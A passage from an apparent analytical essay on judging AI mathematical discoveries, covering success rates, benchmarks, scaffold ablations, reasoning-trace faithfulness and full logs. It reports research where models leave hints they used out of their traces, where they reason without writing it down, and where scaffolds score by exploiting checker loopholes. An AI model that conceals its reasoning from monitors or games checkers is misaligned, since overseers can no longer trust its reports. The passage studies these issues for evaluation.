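| Any result in the release | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution | 234 | 5.9% |
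| A result with a complete Lean certificate | 156 | 3.9% |

A result without a certificate may still be correct. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. These changes would hardly affect the rates.

Each result took little effort compared with the Navier–Stokes run. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes Scientific American's report that a single agent with a single prompt generated almost all of the results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at one to twenty million tokens, or $100 to $1,000.

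This rules out thousands of agents working on each theorem. But an agent could still have searched extensively within the run, since a trace of several million tokens can hold hundreds of abandoned ideas.

The three-hour average also covers only the attempts that produced results. If every failure also took three hours, OpenAI used 12,000 hours of computing, or 32 per result. If each failure took ten hours, it used about 100 hours per result. A single agent with a single prompt could also have been run several times on the same problem. If OpenAI made ten independent attempts at each problem, and every attempt had the same chance of success on every problem, a 9.3% success rate would mean a chance of only about 1% per attempt.

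The most striking result in the release is an exception to this average. It showed that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI stated that this result did not come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues took to mean that it needed far more than three hours of computing. An evaluator who judged the standard procedure by this result would overrate it.

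The successes are also not independent. The release includes a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain type, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof relies on two other results in the same collection, and four of the papers cite the one on the zeta function. If the agent could use its earlier theorems, some of the later problems were easier than when OpenAI drew up the list.

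### A 9% rate and a 9% chance

The 9.3% is an average over all the problems, so the model's chance of solving any given problem may be much higher or lower. The table shows three invented lists of 4,000 problems, and one pass over each would produce 372 solutions on average. On the mixed list, the model has a 90% chance on 300 problems, a 14% chance on 500 and a 1% chance on the other 3,200.

| List | Solved on the first pass | Of those, solved again on a second pass | New solutions on the second pass | Total after ten passes |
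| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every problem has a 9.3% chance | 372 | 35 | 337 | 2,493 |
| 400 problems have a 93% chance, the rest none | 372 | 346 | 26 | 400 |
| Mixed | 372 | 253 | 119 | 995 |

If every problem has the same chance, each success was mostly luck. The model could have solved a different 372, and more attempts would eventually solve most of the list. If 400 problems have a 93% chance, the model solves them almost every time and more attempts would help very little. Selection supplied 3.4 bits per solution in the first case and 0.1 bits in the second.

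Real lists are probably closest to the mixed one, since the experiments with repeated sampling nearly always found that the chance of success varied widely between problems. Neither the published rate nor a longer list can show which of the three cases is right. To find out, OpenAI could pick 40 of the solved problems at random and run the same model on them again, with no access to the first proofs. Solving about 4 of them again would point to equal chances, about 27 to the mixed list, and about 37 to the list with 400 easy problems.

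A high repeat rate would rule out luck between attempts as the main explanation, but the agent could still be running a long search within each attempt, which may succeed just as reliably as reasoning. To test for this, the evaluator would also have to cut the token budget and see how quickly the repeat rate falls.

The success rate also depends on who chose the problems. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% rate with a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. Harder problems could easily explain such a drop, so we can learn little about the model from it unless both problem lists are available.

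### Fixing the rules in advance

First Proof, a project by eleven mathematicians, avoids some of these difficulties by choosing the problems before any AI sees them. For the first round, in February 2026, they took ten lemmas from their own unpublished papers and gave everyone a week to prove them. Nobody could drop a problem afterwards, and the answers were not on the web.

The mathematicians had less control over what participants did during that week. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company ran an internal model on all ten problems. Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, put the number of successes at five. Experts had reviewed outputs and asked the model to expand some of its proofs. For some problems, OpenAI submitted what people judged to be the best of a few attempts, and its chief scientist criticised the method. The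 reported successes therefore came from ten problems but an unknown number of attempts, with some human steering. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that the team thought of the round as an experiment and wanted feedback.

Scientific American reports that the next round had stricter rules, and that only OpenAI and three academic groups agreed to them. A system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University got the best score, six or seven out of ten. It used a ChatGPT model that could consult a "council" of other models when it was stuck. Scientific American also reports that some runs cost almost $1,000 and still gave the wrong answer, which a list of successes would not show.

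Ten problems are too few for a precise estimate: a score of six is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The council is part of the scaffold, so the score is for the whole system. Running the same ChatGPT model alone, with the same budget, would show how much the other models added.

FrontierMath: Open Problems, which the research organisation Epoch AI launched in July 2026, also fixes the number of attempts. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, each model gets four runs per problem, with up to a million output tokens in each. The problems are unsolved questions from working mathematicians, and each comes with a program that checks proposed answers. The model can use a command line, Python and web search, but no mathematician guides it.

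Using only four runs limits how much selection between attempts can contribute, since choosing the best of four supplies at most two bits. Four runs also give little information about failures. A model with a 50% chance of success per run would still fail all four about 6% of the time, and one with a 16% chance would fail all four about half the time. Four failures therefore don't show whether a problem is slightly out of reach or hopeless.

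Some of the problems may have no solution. A program can check an object that someone has found, but not a claim that no such object exists. Epoch AI estimates that at least 10% of the problems, and probably less than 40%, are unsolvable. If 30% were unsolvable, a perfect system would solve only 70%, and nobody would know that it had solved every solvable problem.

Benchmarks that need a checking program favour questions that ask for a concrete object, which are also the questions best suited to guided search. Only 21% of the results in OpenAI's October release were counterexamples, so such benchmarks miss much of what current models can do. Dan Romik, one of the three editors, had predicted in Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary* that AI breakthroughs would stay fairly short and lean heavily towards counterexamples for at least a year. The 199-page zeta function paper contradicted that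 forecast within three months.

The limit of four runs applies only to Epoch AI's own tests. Epoch AI sells access to the checking programs, and OpenAI was the only buyer at launch. A company that has the checker can test as many candidate solutions as it can afford. A solution from such a company would be just as correct, but an evaluator would need the company's logs to know how many attempts it took.

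Even a solution that follows the rules needs further examination. Daniel Litt, another of the editors, wrote that for many problems we can tell only afterwards whether a model did something new or scaled up existing ideas or computing. Epoch AI removes a problem from the benchmark once an AI has solved it, because later solutions would no longer be discoveries. This makes sense for a list of open problems, but it misses useful evidence. Between the first success and the publication of the answer, the same model could attempt the problem another hundred times, and the number of successes would show how lucky the first one was.

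## What remains when parts of a discovery system are removed

A success rate measures the model, scaffold, prompt and checker together. Researchers can find out what one part contributes by running an ablation, in which they remove that part, keep everything else the same and compare the results. If the score falls by more than it normally varies between runs, the part was useful.

Keeping the budget the same takes some care, because most parts use some of it. Suppose a scaffold spends half its tokens reviewing old candidates. Without the reviews, it could generate twice as many new ones on the same budget. Comparing equal numbers of candidates would show whether reviewing makes each candidate better. A matched-budget baseline, a simpler method given the same money, tokens or evaluations, would show whether the reviews improve the results more than the extra candidates would.

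Removing one part at a time can mislead when two parts do the same job, because taking out either one alone changes nothing and both look useless. Removing part of the scaffold also leaves the model that proposes candidates unchanged, so any reasoning it does within an attempt is present in both versions and the comparison can't measure it.

### Nine mathematical bounds for $20 each

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods. Independent sampling gives the model the same prompt repeatedly and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling asks for 20 programs, picks three at random from those that ran successfully, and puts them and their scores into the prompt for the next 20. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve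 paper. The table shows five of these problems.

| Problem | Better score | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential | Record before AlphaEvolve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total radius of 26 circles packed in a square | Higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.634 |
| Smallest triangle formed by 11 points | Higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.036 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8892 |
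| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions | Higher | 402 | 438 | 438 | 592 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3523 |

Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems and tied it on two others. Sequential sampling beat it on four and tied it on two. On both of the problems independent sampling won, and on three of the four that sequential sampling won, neither the sampling method nor ShinkaEvolve matched the record that existed before AlphaEvolve. On the second autocorrelation inequality, ShinkaEvolve was the only one of the three methods to beat the old record.

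The experiment is therefore good evidence that elaborate selection rules add little on a small budget, but weaker evidence about runs that set records. It also included only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. ShinkaEvolve mixed cheaper models with Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the simple methods used only Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three methods had a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens per call, so the comparison provides little evidence about models that reason at length.

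Removing the evolutionary scaffold left two kinds of search in place. Independent sampling is still a form of guided search, because the checker selects the best result. Each program could also run its own numerical search for up to five minutes, so 1,000 programs could search for more than 80 hours in total.

### Prompts and formulations

ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for the circle problem includes expert advice: the best known total, a suggestion to use circles of different sizes with some at the corners and edges, and recommendations for particular optimisation tools. ShinkaEvolve reached its best known packing in three out of three runs with this prompt, and in one out of three with a prompt that only described the task.

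Three runs with each prompt are too few to be sure that the expert advice helped. If the prompts were equally good and four of the six runs succeeded, those four would include all three expert-prompt runs 20% of the time. The advice didn't help the simple methods, whose totals fell to 2.626 for independent sampling and 2.621 for sequential sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the prompt was written to correct mistakes ShinkaEvolve tends to make. If so, giving every method the same prompt isn't always fair, because the prompt may have been tailored to one of them. A better comparison would test each method with both a plain prompt and a prompt tuned for that method, with equal tuning effort for each.

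The formulation of the problem had a clearer effect. The uncertainty inequality limits how close to zero a function and its Fourier transform can both stop being negative. Each suitable function gives an upper bound on a constant, and a smaller upper bound is better. AlphaEvolve and all three methods in the $20 test built their functions from the same four polynomials. They all improved the earlier bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and none got below that.

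Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight polynomials and rescaled them to reduce numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, every method reached 0.3482. The new formulation improved the bound about twenty times as much as searching within the old one had. They tried the reverse on the circle problem, limiting each radius to 0.1, and every method stopped at 2.514.

People chose the polynomials, much as people chose the two columns of planetary data for BACON. No selection rule could have found the better bound while the checker accepted only the old type of function. An agent could in principle suggest a larger class of functions, but an evaluator would have to allow the agent to change the formulation and record when it did so.

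The AlphaEvolve study covers 67 problems, many more than the $20 test, but its successes also don't show how much AlphaEvolve's scaffold added to its model and its users' expertise. Georgiev and colleagues state that AlphaEvolve is mainly for constructing objects with good numerical properties and is not a general solver. They found that it often invented specialised search heuristics for different phases of the optimisation, which is a real contribution from the system. But as with the Nikodym sets, a hint or a good formulation could determine whether it improved a bound or got stuck.

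### Whether any scaffold is best

Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, used far more runs, testing 30 scaffolds on 12 combinations of model and problem and generating more than 3.1 million candidates. Their baseline always modified the best program found so far. They then added parts of larger systems to it one at a time, such as a bigger archive, occasional random choices and separate populations.

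No scaffold was reliably best, and versions of OpenEvolve, another open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, generally did worse than simpler designs. Some additions helped with one model and problem but hurt with another. The baseline had 30 or 100 runs for each combination, so these results are more reliable than those from a single run. But the models were fairly small (3 billion to 120 billion parameters), and each run had at most 1,600 candidates.

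A different budget can also change the ranking. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of separate runs and the length of each. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with one run was the best with forty. The $20 test might therefore have had a different winner at $2 or $2,000.

Some evidence also favours elaborate scaffolds. Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *CODEEVOLVE*, found that their evolutionary system beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with the same model and number of evaluations. In their ablations, no single part explained the results, and the parts worked best together. This doesn't contradict the $20 test, because one evolutionary system can beat two others without beating plain sampling.

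### An agent that had to follow the scientific method

In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) built a scaffold that made an agent form a hypothesis, predict a score, write code, test it and explain any difference from the prediction. The agent's task was to write a program that finds short DNA patterns where certain proteins attach. Its program scored 0.842 on average, compared with 0.803 for STREME, a standard tool. The score is roughly the chance that a program ranks a real binding sequence above a decoy.

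Smith then tested ten versions of the scaffold, most with parts removed, and ran each ten times for 15 rounds per run. He compared them with fresh draws, in which a new agent with no memory of earlier attempts wrote one program. The fair comparison for a 15-round run is the best of 15 fresh draws.

| Version | Average best score after 15 rounds or draws |
| --- | --- |
| Minimal prompt plus the last attempt | 0.890 |
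| Loop without the scientific-method steps | 0.846 |
| Best of 15 fresh draws | 0.846 |
| Full scaffold, with only a total score as feedback | 0.832 |
| Full scaffold | 0.794 |

Seven of the ten versions did not beat the fresh draws. Four of the seven, including the full scaffold, were clearly worse, and the other three were about equal. A run with the full scaffold used about 111 million tokens, seven to eight times as many as 15 draws. Most of the extra tokens went to repeatedly rereading its own records.

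Smith registered the plan before the first run, which makes it harder to pick only the convenient comparisons. He originally assumed that removing parts could not improve the score. He stopped the tests based on this assumption when they had no realistic chance of succeeding, and labelled the finding that removing parts did improve the score as post hoc. He also added the minimal prompt, the best version, after the study had begun. Ten runs per version were enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.06 or more. The gap between the minimal prompt and the full scaffold is larger than that, but most of the effects of single parts are not.

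Smith concluded from these results that language models "do not reason their way past what training placed in the weights". The experiment can't support that conclusion, because every version and every fresh draw used the same model, GLM-4.7. Each fresh draw also used about a million tokens, so the agent could analyse the problem and revise its code at length within a single draw. The scaffold could have made the same difference whether the agent reasoned well within each draw or not at all.

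Some of Smith's other measurements are more informative about reasoning. In the versions that required predictions, the actual score fell within the agent's predicted range only 32% to 61% of the time. Most of the wrong predictions were too optimistic, and the predictions didn't improve during a run. An agent that understood why its changes worked should have learned to predict their effects better. It would help to know how well a specialist predicts the scores from the same information.

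Smith also tested the programs on separate data. The best program from the full scaffold scored 0.877, the best fresh draw 0.876 and the best from the minimal prompt 0.874. He took this near-tie as a sign that all the methods were extracting the same knowledge from the model. But these were the highest scores among many programs he tested on that data. The best fresh draw had scored only 0.802 on the measure available during the search, so an agent choosing by that measure would probably have discarded it. The result shows that the model could write such a program in one draw, but not that 15 draws would usually produce one.

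Selecting programs by the available score could make the final program worse. In one run, that score kept rising while the score on the separate data rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699. The minimal prompt's lead may also be partly due to overfitting, since the lead disappeared on the separate data.

The study covers one task, one model and one researcher's scaffold. Specialists have worked on DNA patterns for decades, so the model had probably learned most of the necessary methods. Its best-known program combined standard methods with two strategies that Smith did not find in existing tools. That combination could have come from inference or lucky recombination, and we can't tell which by removing worksheets from the scaffold. Other researchers would need to repeat the experiment on problems where standard methods fail.

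### Formal proofs with a basic loop

Mathematical proofs are a harder test for simple scaffolds because a proof checker gives no partial score. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

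In the full system, several agents wrote proofs in Lean and shared their unfinished work. A cheaper model ranked the unfinished proofs, and evolutionary search used the rankings to choose which to develop. The agents could also send smaller steps to AlphaProof, a specialised theorem prover. The basic version had no ranking, evolutionary search or AlphaProof. Its agents worked separately, revised their proofs in response to Lean's error messages and left notes for their own next attempts.

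After the main run, Tsoukalas and colleagues gave the basic version the nine Erdős problems that the full system had solved, and it solved all nine. The basic version cost two to five times as much as the full system on two of the harder problems, but about half as much on the others. The full system's extra parts therefore made some difficult proofs cheaper, but none of the nine required them.

The full system had already solved all nine problems, so they were not a random sample. Running the basic version on the other 344 could reveal problems that only the basic version can solve. It would also give a fair overall success rate for each version.

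Removing the evolutionary part of the system would not remove the agent's ability to narrow a problem by inference. The agent did this in one of the proofs, within a large guided search. The problem concerned sums of two numbers, one written in base 3 and the other in base 4, using only the digits 0 and 1. When AlphaProof failed on an important step, the agent judged the step too large and proposed measuring the gaps in the sums at sizes where a power of 3 is close to a power of 4. AlphaProof then proved the smaller pieces that resulted.

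Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, later ran a simple agent on the same 492 conjectures. Using Claude Opus 4.8, the agent resolved 147, compared with 44 for DeepMind's system, at a similar cost per solution. Both the scaffold and the model changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. DeepMind's system used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out about three months before Claude Opus 4.8.

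Adamczewski's tests on a random subset of 100 conjectures provide cleaner evidence. With the model held fixed, neither a more elaborate agent with subagents and persistent memory nor an agent with access to 476,000 mathematics papers did better. So a lack of access to papers probably didn't hold the agents back, although the models may already have known the relevant ones.

The simple agent's solutions also show why a scaffold's design doesn't settle whether a result came from search or reasoning. One solution, which cost $56, disproved a conjecture with the counterexample n = 550,172 and a large certified computation. Another, which cost $86, proved a bound on the remainders of square numbers using Gauss sums and other tools from analytic number theory. The computation looks more like search and the proof more like directed reasoning, though reading the log of either run could change that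 judgement.

### Letting the model direct the search

In most of these systems, a fixed rule selects the earlier candidates shown to the model. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) removes that rule. Its agent searches a database of past ideas and results, runs its own experiments and decides what to try next. It can use a standard search rule, combine several or make up its own. Occasionally, a fresh agent takes over with the same database, so it isn't tied to its predecessor's reasoning.

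On eleven mathematical and systems tasks, AgentDiscover matched or beat every baseline that used the same model. On a separate code-optimisation task, where all the systems used Claude Opus 5 with the same budget, AgentDiscover produced the fastest program. This suggests that a strong model can choose where to search better than a fixed rule can. That would fit Smith's finding that mandatory steps hindered his agent, although his agent used a different model.

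AgentDiscover also added a database, reusable tools and messages that keep the agent on course, so its lead doesn't measure the value of the model's choices alone. A direct test would keep all of these but use a fixed rule to choose which past work the agent sees. The budget should cover everything the agent runs, because counting only submitted candidates would miss its private experiments.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that several checkers used in earlier work had loopholes that let a program score well without solving the task. A scaffold could score higher in an ablation because it is better at finding such loopholes. Researchers should check the best-scoring programs produced with and without the removed part before crediting that part for the difference.

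### The missing comparison

These experiments mostly vary the scaffold and keep the proposer. To measure how much the proposer's reasoning contributes, an evaluator would instead keep the scaffold, replace the proposer with a weaker or non-reasoning one, and give both proposers the same total budget. The replacement could then try more candidates, since each would use less of the budget.

In the invented example below, a strong model writes 2,000 programs for $20, and a model at a tenth of the price writes 20,000.

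| Proposer | Programs | Chance of success per program | Chance of at least one success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong model | 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 86% |
| Cheap model, slightly worse | 20,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 98% |
| Cheap model, much worse | 20,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 18% |

Suppose a weaker model replaces the strong one and gets ten times as many independent attempts. The extra attempts can make up for at most a tenfold lower chance of success per attempt, or about 3.3 bits. If the weaker model still succeeds, extra search can replace whatever the strong model adds. If it fails, the strong model's proposals were worth more than 3.3 bits, but they could be better because of its reasoning or its knowledge.

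To separate these, the evaluator should also run the strong model with its reasoning trace switched off. The model would have the same or nearly the same knowledge but could not work through the problem in writing. It could still do some reasoning internally or in the program it writes, so this test gives a lower limit on what reasoning contributes. A third proposer that makes random changes to code would show how much the scaffold and checker can do without a language model.

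A few existing results come close to this comparison, but they support different conclusions. Assumpção and colleagues used a small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, to beat AlphaEvolve's reported scores on two circle-packing problems, at about a tenth of the cost of using leading closed models. But smaller Gemini models solved none of the Erdős problems when Tsoukalas and colleagues used them in their basic proof system. That result would be decisive only if the smaller models were run on the same budget as the larger one.

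Adamczewski tested two models with the same simple agent and the same spending limit of $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30% of the conjectures, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, from Google's cheaper line of models, resolved 22%. Gemini's lower price allowed a longer run on each conjecture, but not many fresh attempts. Gemini 3.5 Flash is also a capable model, so a much weaker one might do far worse.

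Partial scores may explain the difference, since attempts at circle packing receive them and attempts at proofs don't. If so, a low-compute proposer should catch up on proofs when the checker can confirm useful intermediate steps. An evaluator could test this by running both proposers on the same theorems, with and without a list of intermediate statements to prove.

The total budget also has to include the cost of checking. In the example, a program from the strong model costs one cent and one from the cheap model a tenth of a cent. If checking each program costs another cent, $20 pays for 1,000 programs from the strong model and about 1,800 from the cheap one, so the cheap model supplies less than twice as many programs instead of ten times as many. On problems where each check is a laboratory experiment, the same budget would pay for almost as many proposals from the strong model as from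 the cheap one, and the comparison would depend almost entirely on the quality of the proposals.

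## What reasoning traces and model internals can show

To tell whether a proposer searched or reasoned within a single attempt, an evaluator has to examine the text the model wrote or its network's activity during that attempt.

A reasoning trace seems to contain what a success rate leaves out. It gives the model's ideas in order, including the dead ends, and shows where the useful idea first appears. If number fields come up after two false starts, with a reason for turning to them, that looks like directed reasoning, whereas finding them after 200 unrelated ideas looks like search. Shankar reads the unit distance trace this way, describing a quick survey of many areas followed by methodical work on one.

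It depends on two assumptions. The model must have used what it wrote, and it must have written down most of what it considered.

### Whether models use what they write

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested the first assumption on a task where a program can check every line of a trace. In *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), the group trained half-billion-parameter models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The training traces came from A-star, a standard search algorithm. A-star scores each cell by adding the steps taken to reach it to an estimate of the steps remaining, and always explores the cell with the lowest score next. For example, a cell seven steps from the start, and four columns and three rows from the goal, scores 7 + 4 + 3 = 14. The trace records each cell the algorithm adds to its list of cells to explore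 and each cell it finishes with.

The models often wrote invalid traces and then gave correct paths. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the models used the traces as A-star does, or measure how much they searched by counting the explored cells. The group also trained models on traces swapped between mazes, so that each trace described the wrong maze. These models did about as well as those trained on correct traces, and better on types of maze absent from training. Reinforcement learning produced more correct paths without making the traces more valid. Traces were also not reliably longer for mazes that needed more computation.

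The traces still helped, since models trained only on solutions did clearly worse. A 2024 paper from New York University found that even strings of dots could work in place of a written chain of thought. Quanta Magazine quotes co-author William Merrill, who sees "no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful". Dots contain no information about the problem, so the benefit presumably comes from the extra computation the network does while processing them.

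Both experiments show that a trace can help a model without meaning anything to a reader. They are weaker evidence about large models, because the maze models were trained only on mazes. A large model is trained on millions of explanations in which later steps follow from earlier ones, and it may have learned to build on its own earlier steps in the same way.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tested large models directly, one reasoning step at a time. They cut the trace off after a step, added the words "The final result is", and measured the model's confidence in the answer it gave after the full trace. Then they slightly changed the numbers in that step and measured again. They made this comparison twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The step's score is the average size of the two differences in confidence.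 An invented example shows why they need both comparisons.

| Earlier steps | Confidence with the original step | Confidence with the changed step | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | 92% | 90% | 0.02 |
| Changed | 55% | 15% | 0.40 |

The score is 0.21. The first row alone would make the step look useless, but only because the model could get the same information from other steps.

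Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less, meaning that changing it moves the model's confidence by half a percentage point or less on average. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. When a 7-billion-parameter model took AIME questions, only 6.4% of its steps scored above 0.3, meaning that changing them moved its confidence by more than 30 percentage points on average.

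Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy, while deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Zhao and colleagues also trained a 30-billion-parameter model on traces shortened in this way. On MATH its average trace fell from 732 to 488 tokens, and its accuracy stayed at 88%. (They describe this as a 66% reduction, but the figures give 33%.)

The label "decorative" is misleading when the goal is to tell search from reasoning. Suppose a model tries to factor an equation, fails, and then solves it with a substitution. Changing a number in the failed attempt would hardly affect the final answer, so the attempt would probably count as decorative. But the model produced and rejected it as a candidate, and an evaluator wants to count such candidates. Deleting the dead ends afterwards shows that the model can answer without them once it has the right idea, but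 not that it would have found the idea without them.

The score is therefore better at identifying the steps that support the final answer than at measuring how much the model searched. Because the test changes numbers, it also suits calculations better than decisions such as trying another branch of mathematics.

### Hints that models leave out

A trace can also omit something the model used. To test for this, researchers insert a hint into a question, such as "An expert thinks the answer is B", and look at the cases where the model changes its answer to B. They count the trace as faithful if it mentions the hint. When Anthropic ran such tests in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%.

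Recall and steering can be hard to detect from a reasoning trace. A model that half remembers a published proof could write out a derivation without mentioning the memory, and a reader would take it for original reasoning. A trace that mentions no source is therefore weak evidence that the model had none.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives a reason not to apply the low percentages from hint tests to all traces. It rates each step in a trace by its influence on the model's final answer, and finds that a model given a hint mostly writes steps with no important influence. The model already has an answer, so it doesn't need the trace to reach one. Hint tests therefore examine traces when they are least likely to matter. An open problem is close to the opposite situation, because nobody has supplied the answer.

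### Kambhampati, Bubeck and the age of the models

*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should not treat traces as a view of the model's thinking. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, whose traces mixed English and Chinese, then used extra data and filtering to make the traces of the released version, R1, easier to read. Some of their resemblance to human working therefore came from a decision about presentation. Kambhampati and colleagues also object to treating the word "aha" in a trace as a sudden realisation, because the model's next pass differs from the previous one only in having one more word in its input.

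Kambhampati hypothesizes that the text of a reasoning trace helps a model retrieve an answer, much as mumbling related words can jog a person's memory. He thinks describing each step of a solution in advance would be harder for a language model than guessing the solution. McDermott's warning about hopeful names for parts of programs also applies to "reasoning trace", so the name is not evidence for either side.

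The argument about "aha" is not conclusive, because the network could have worked something out during the pass that produced the word. There is also some evidence that the type of step in the text reflects what the network is doing. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) compared the network's activity during steps such as formulating the problem, dividing up the goal and making deductions. The activity alone was enough to tell the steps apart, most clearly in the middle layers, and neither the choice of words nor their position explained the difference. The network also represented the same word differently in different types of step. Still, a model could be in a "deduction" state and write a deduction that has little to do with its answer.

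Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects much of the critical research. Apple researchers had reported a complete collapse in accuracy on fairly simple puzzles, but Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that those results were due to a quirk in the training of now-obsolete models. He said models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem.

Bubeck may well be right about the puzzles, and the researchers Quanta interviewed agreed that failures of small open models may not carry over to the newest commercial ones. But Apple's study measured whether models got the right answers, and his reply does not address whether a model that gets the right answer used the steps it wrote. Zhao and colleagues found many decorative steps in Kimi-K2.6, a 2026 model with about a trillion parameters, so the age of the models does not explain that result. However, larger models in their tests generally had fewer such steps,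 and only the companies can run the same test on models like the one that solved the unit distance problem.

### Tasks that need a written trace

A reasoning trace probably matters more when the model needs it to reach its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* predicts that a larger share of steps will be influential on harder sets of questions, because on easy questions the model would reach the same answer whatever it wrote.

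The structure of the networks provides another reason. A language model produces each word in one pass through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps that depend on one another can fit into a pass. If the model writes down an intermediate result, the next pass can start from it. Dots provide more passes, but they can't carry a finished result back to the first layer. A model can add two small numbers without writing out the steps, but it almost certainly has to use the text to work out a proof many pages long in which each lemma relies on earlier ones.

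The trace of a long proof is therefore better evidence than the trace of a competition question, at least about how the argument fits together. It is weaker evidence about how the model chose the idea behind the argument, because that choice may take only a few steps, which could all happen before the model writes anything about it.

Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. A short trace from such a model could mean that it needed few ideas, or that it considered many and wrote down one.

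### Rewritten summaries and full logs

Outsiders can rarely examine the traces behind the most important results. OpenAI has not published raw traces from its reasoning models since it released the first one in 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy.

Bubeck said of the unit distance proof, "We have released the chain of thought." According to Quanta, the published document is a "rewritten summary" that two human experts produced with Codex, while OpenAI describes it as an abridged version. Unlike an abridgement, a rewrite may not keep the model's original wording. The model's remark linking large degrees to counterexamples is some of the best evidence of directed reasoning in the document, but if the experts rewrote it, the apparent insight could be partly theirs.

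A summary also distorts how much of the original trace went to each idea. People who know which idea worked tend to keep the passages that lead to it. If a raw trace contains 300 abandoned constructions and the summary mentions six, a reader who relies on the summary will underestimate how much the model searched by a factor of 50, or about 5.6 bits.

Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish the raw text of a reasoning trace from later explanations of it, written to teach or persuade, and from tool calls, which have effects outside the model. A tool call is solid evidence whether or not the trace is reliable. If a log contains a program that tested four million polynomial maps, together with its output, then the search took place, even if the trace describes the result as an inspired guess.

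*The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026), a primer from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), likewise treats an AI system's actions, outputs and any other available information as evidence of what it is doing. A full log for a claimed discovery would need at least the following records.

| Record | What an evaluator could learn from it |
| --- | --- |
| Every attempt, including failures and runs that people stopped early | How many attempts were behind the success |
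| The raw trace of each attempt, with times | Which ideas the model dropped, and how long it spent on each |
| Tool calls, with inputs and outputs | How much searching programs did, and what feedback the model received |
| Search results and documents that the agent opened | Whether the answer, or most of it, was already available |
| Human messages and every version of the prompt | Which hints the model received, and who chose the direction |
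| Messages between agents, and the model version for each run | Which attempts were independent |

The records are most useful together. If an agent opened a paper on towers of number fields an hour before its trace first mentioned such towers, the paper probably supplied the idea. If it opened the paper an hour afterwards, it was more likely checking that the towers it wanted exist. The trace might read the same in both cases, so a reader would need the times to distinguish them.

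The human messages should include those from earlier sessions on the same problem, because a person who has watched ten failures can write a much better eleventh prompt. A reader who saw only the last session would credit the model with what the person had learned from the first ten.

A company that wants to keep its raw traces private could still let an outside evaluator read them and publish the number of separate approaches, the point where the successful one first appeared, and the number of candidates that programs tested. These figures would be more informative than several pages of prose rewritten from the traces. The evaluator would have to define a "separate approach" before reading, since one definition could easily give ten times as many as another.

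Even a complete log would leave out what the model learned in training and the computation it doesn't write out. To study that computation, researchers have to look at the network itself.

### Finding an unwritten step

As a language model processes text, each layer turns one long list of numbers, called activations, into another. Researchers can often find a pattern in the activations that correlates with a concept, but the pattern could be a by-product of other computation. To test whether the model uses the pattern, they change it, leave the rest of the activations alone, and see whether the answer changes as expected if the model uses it.

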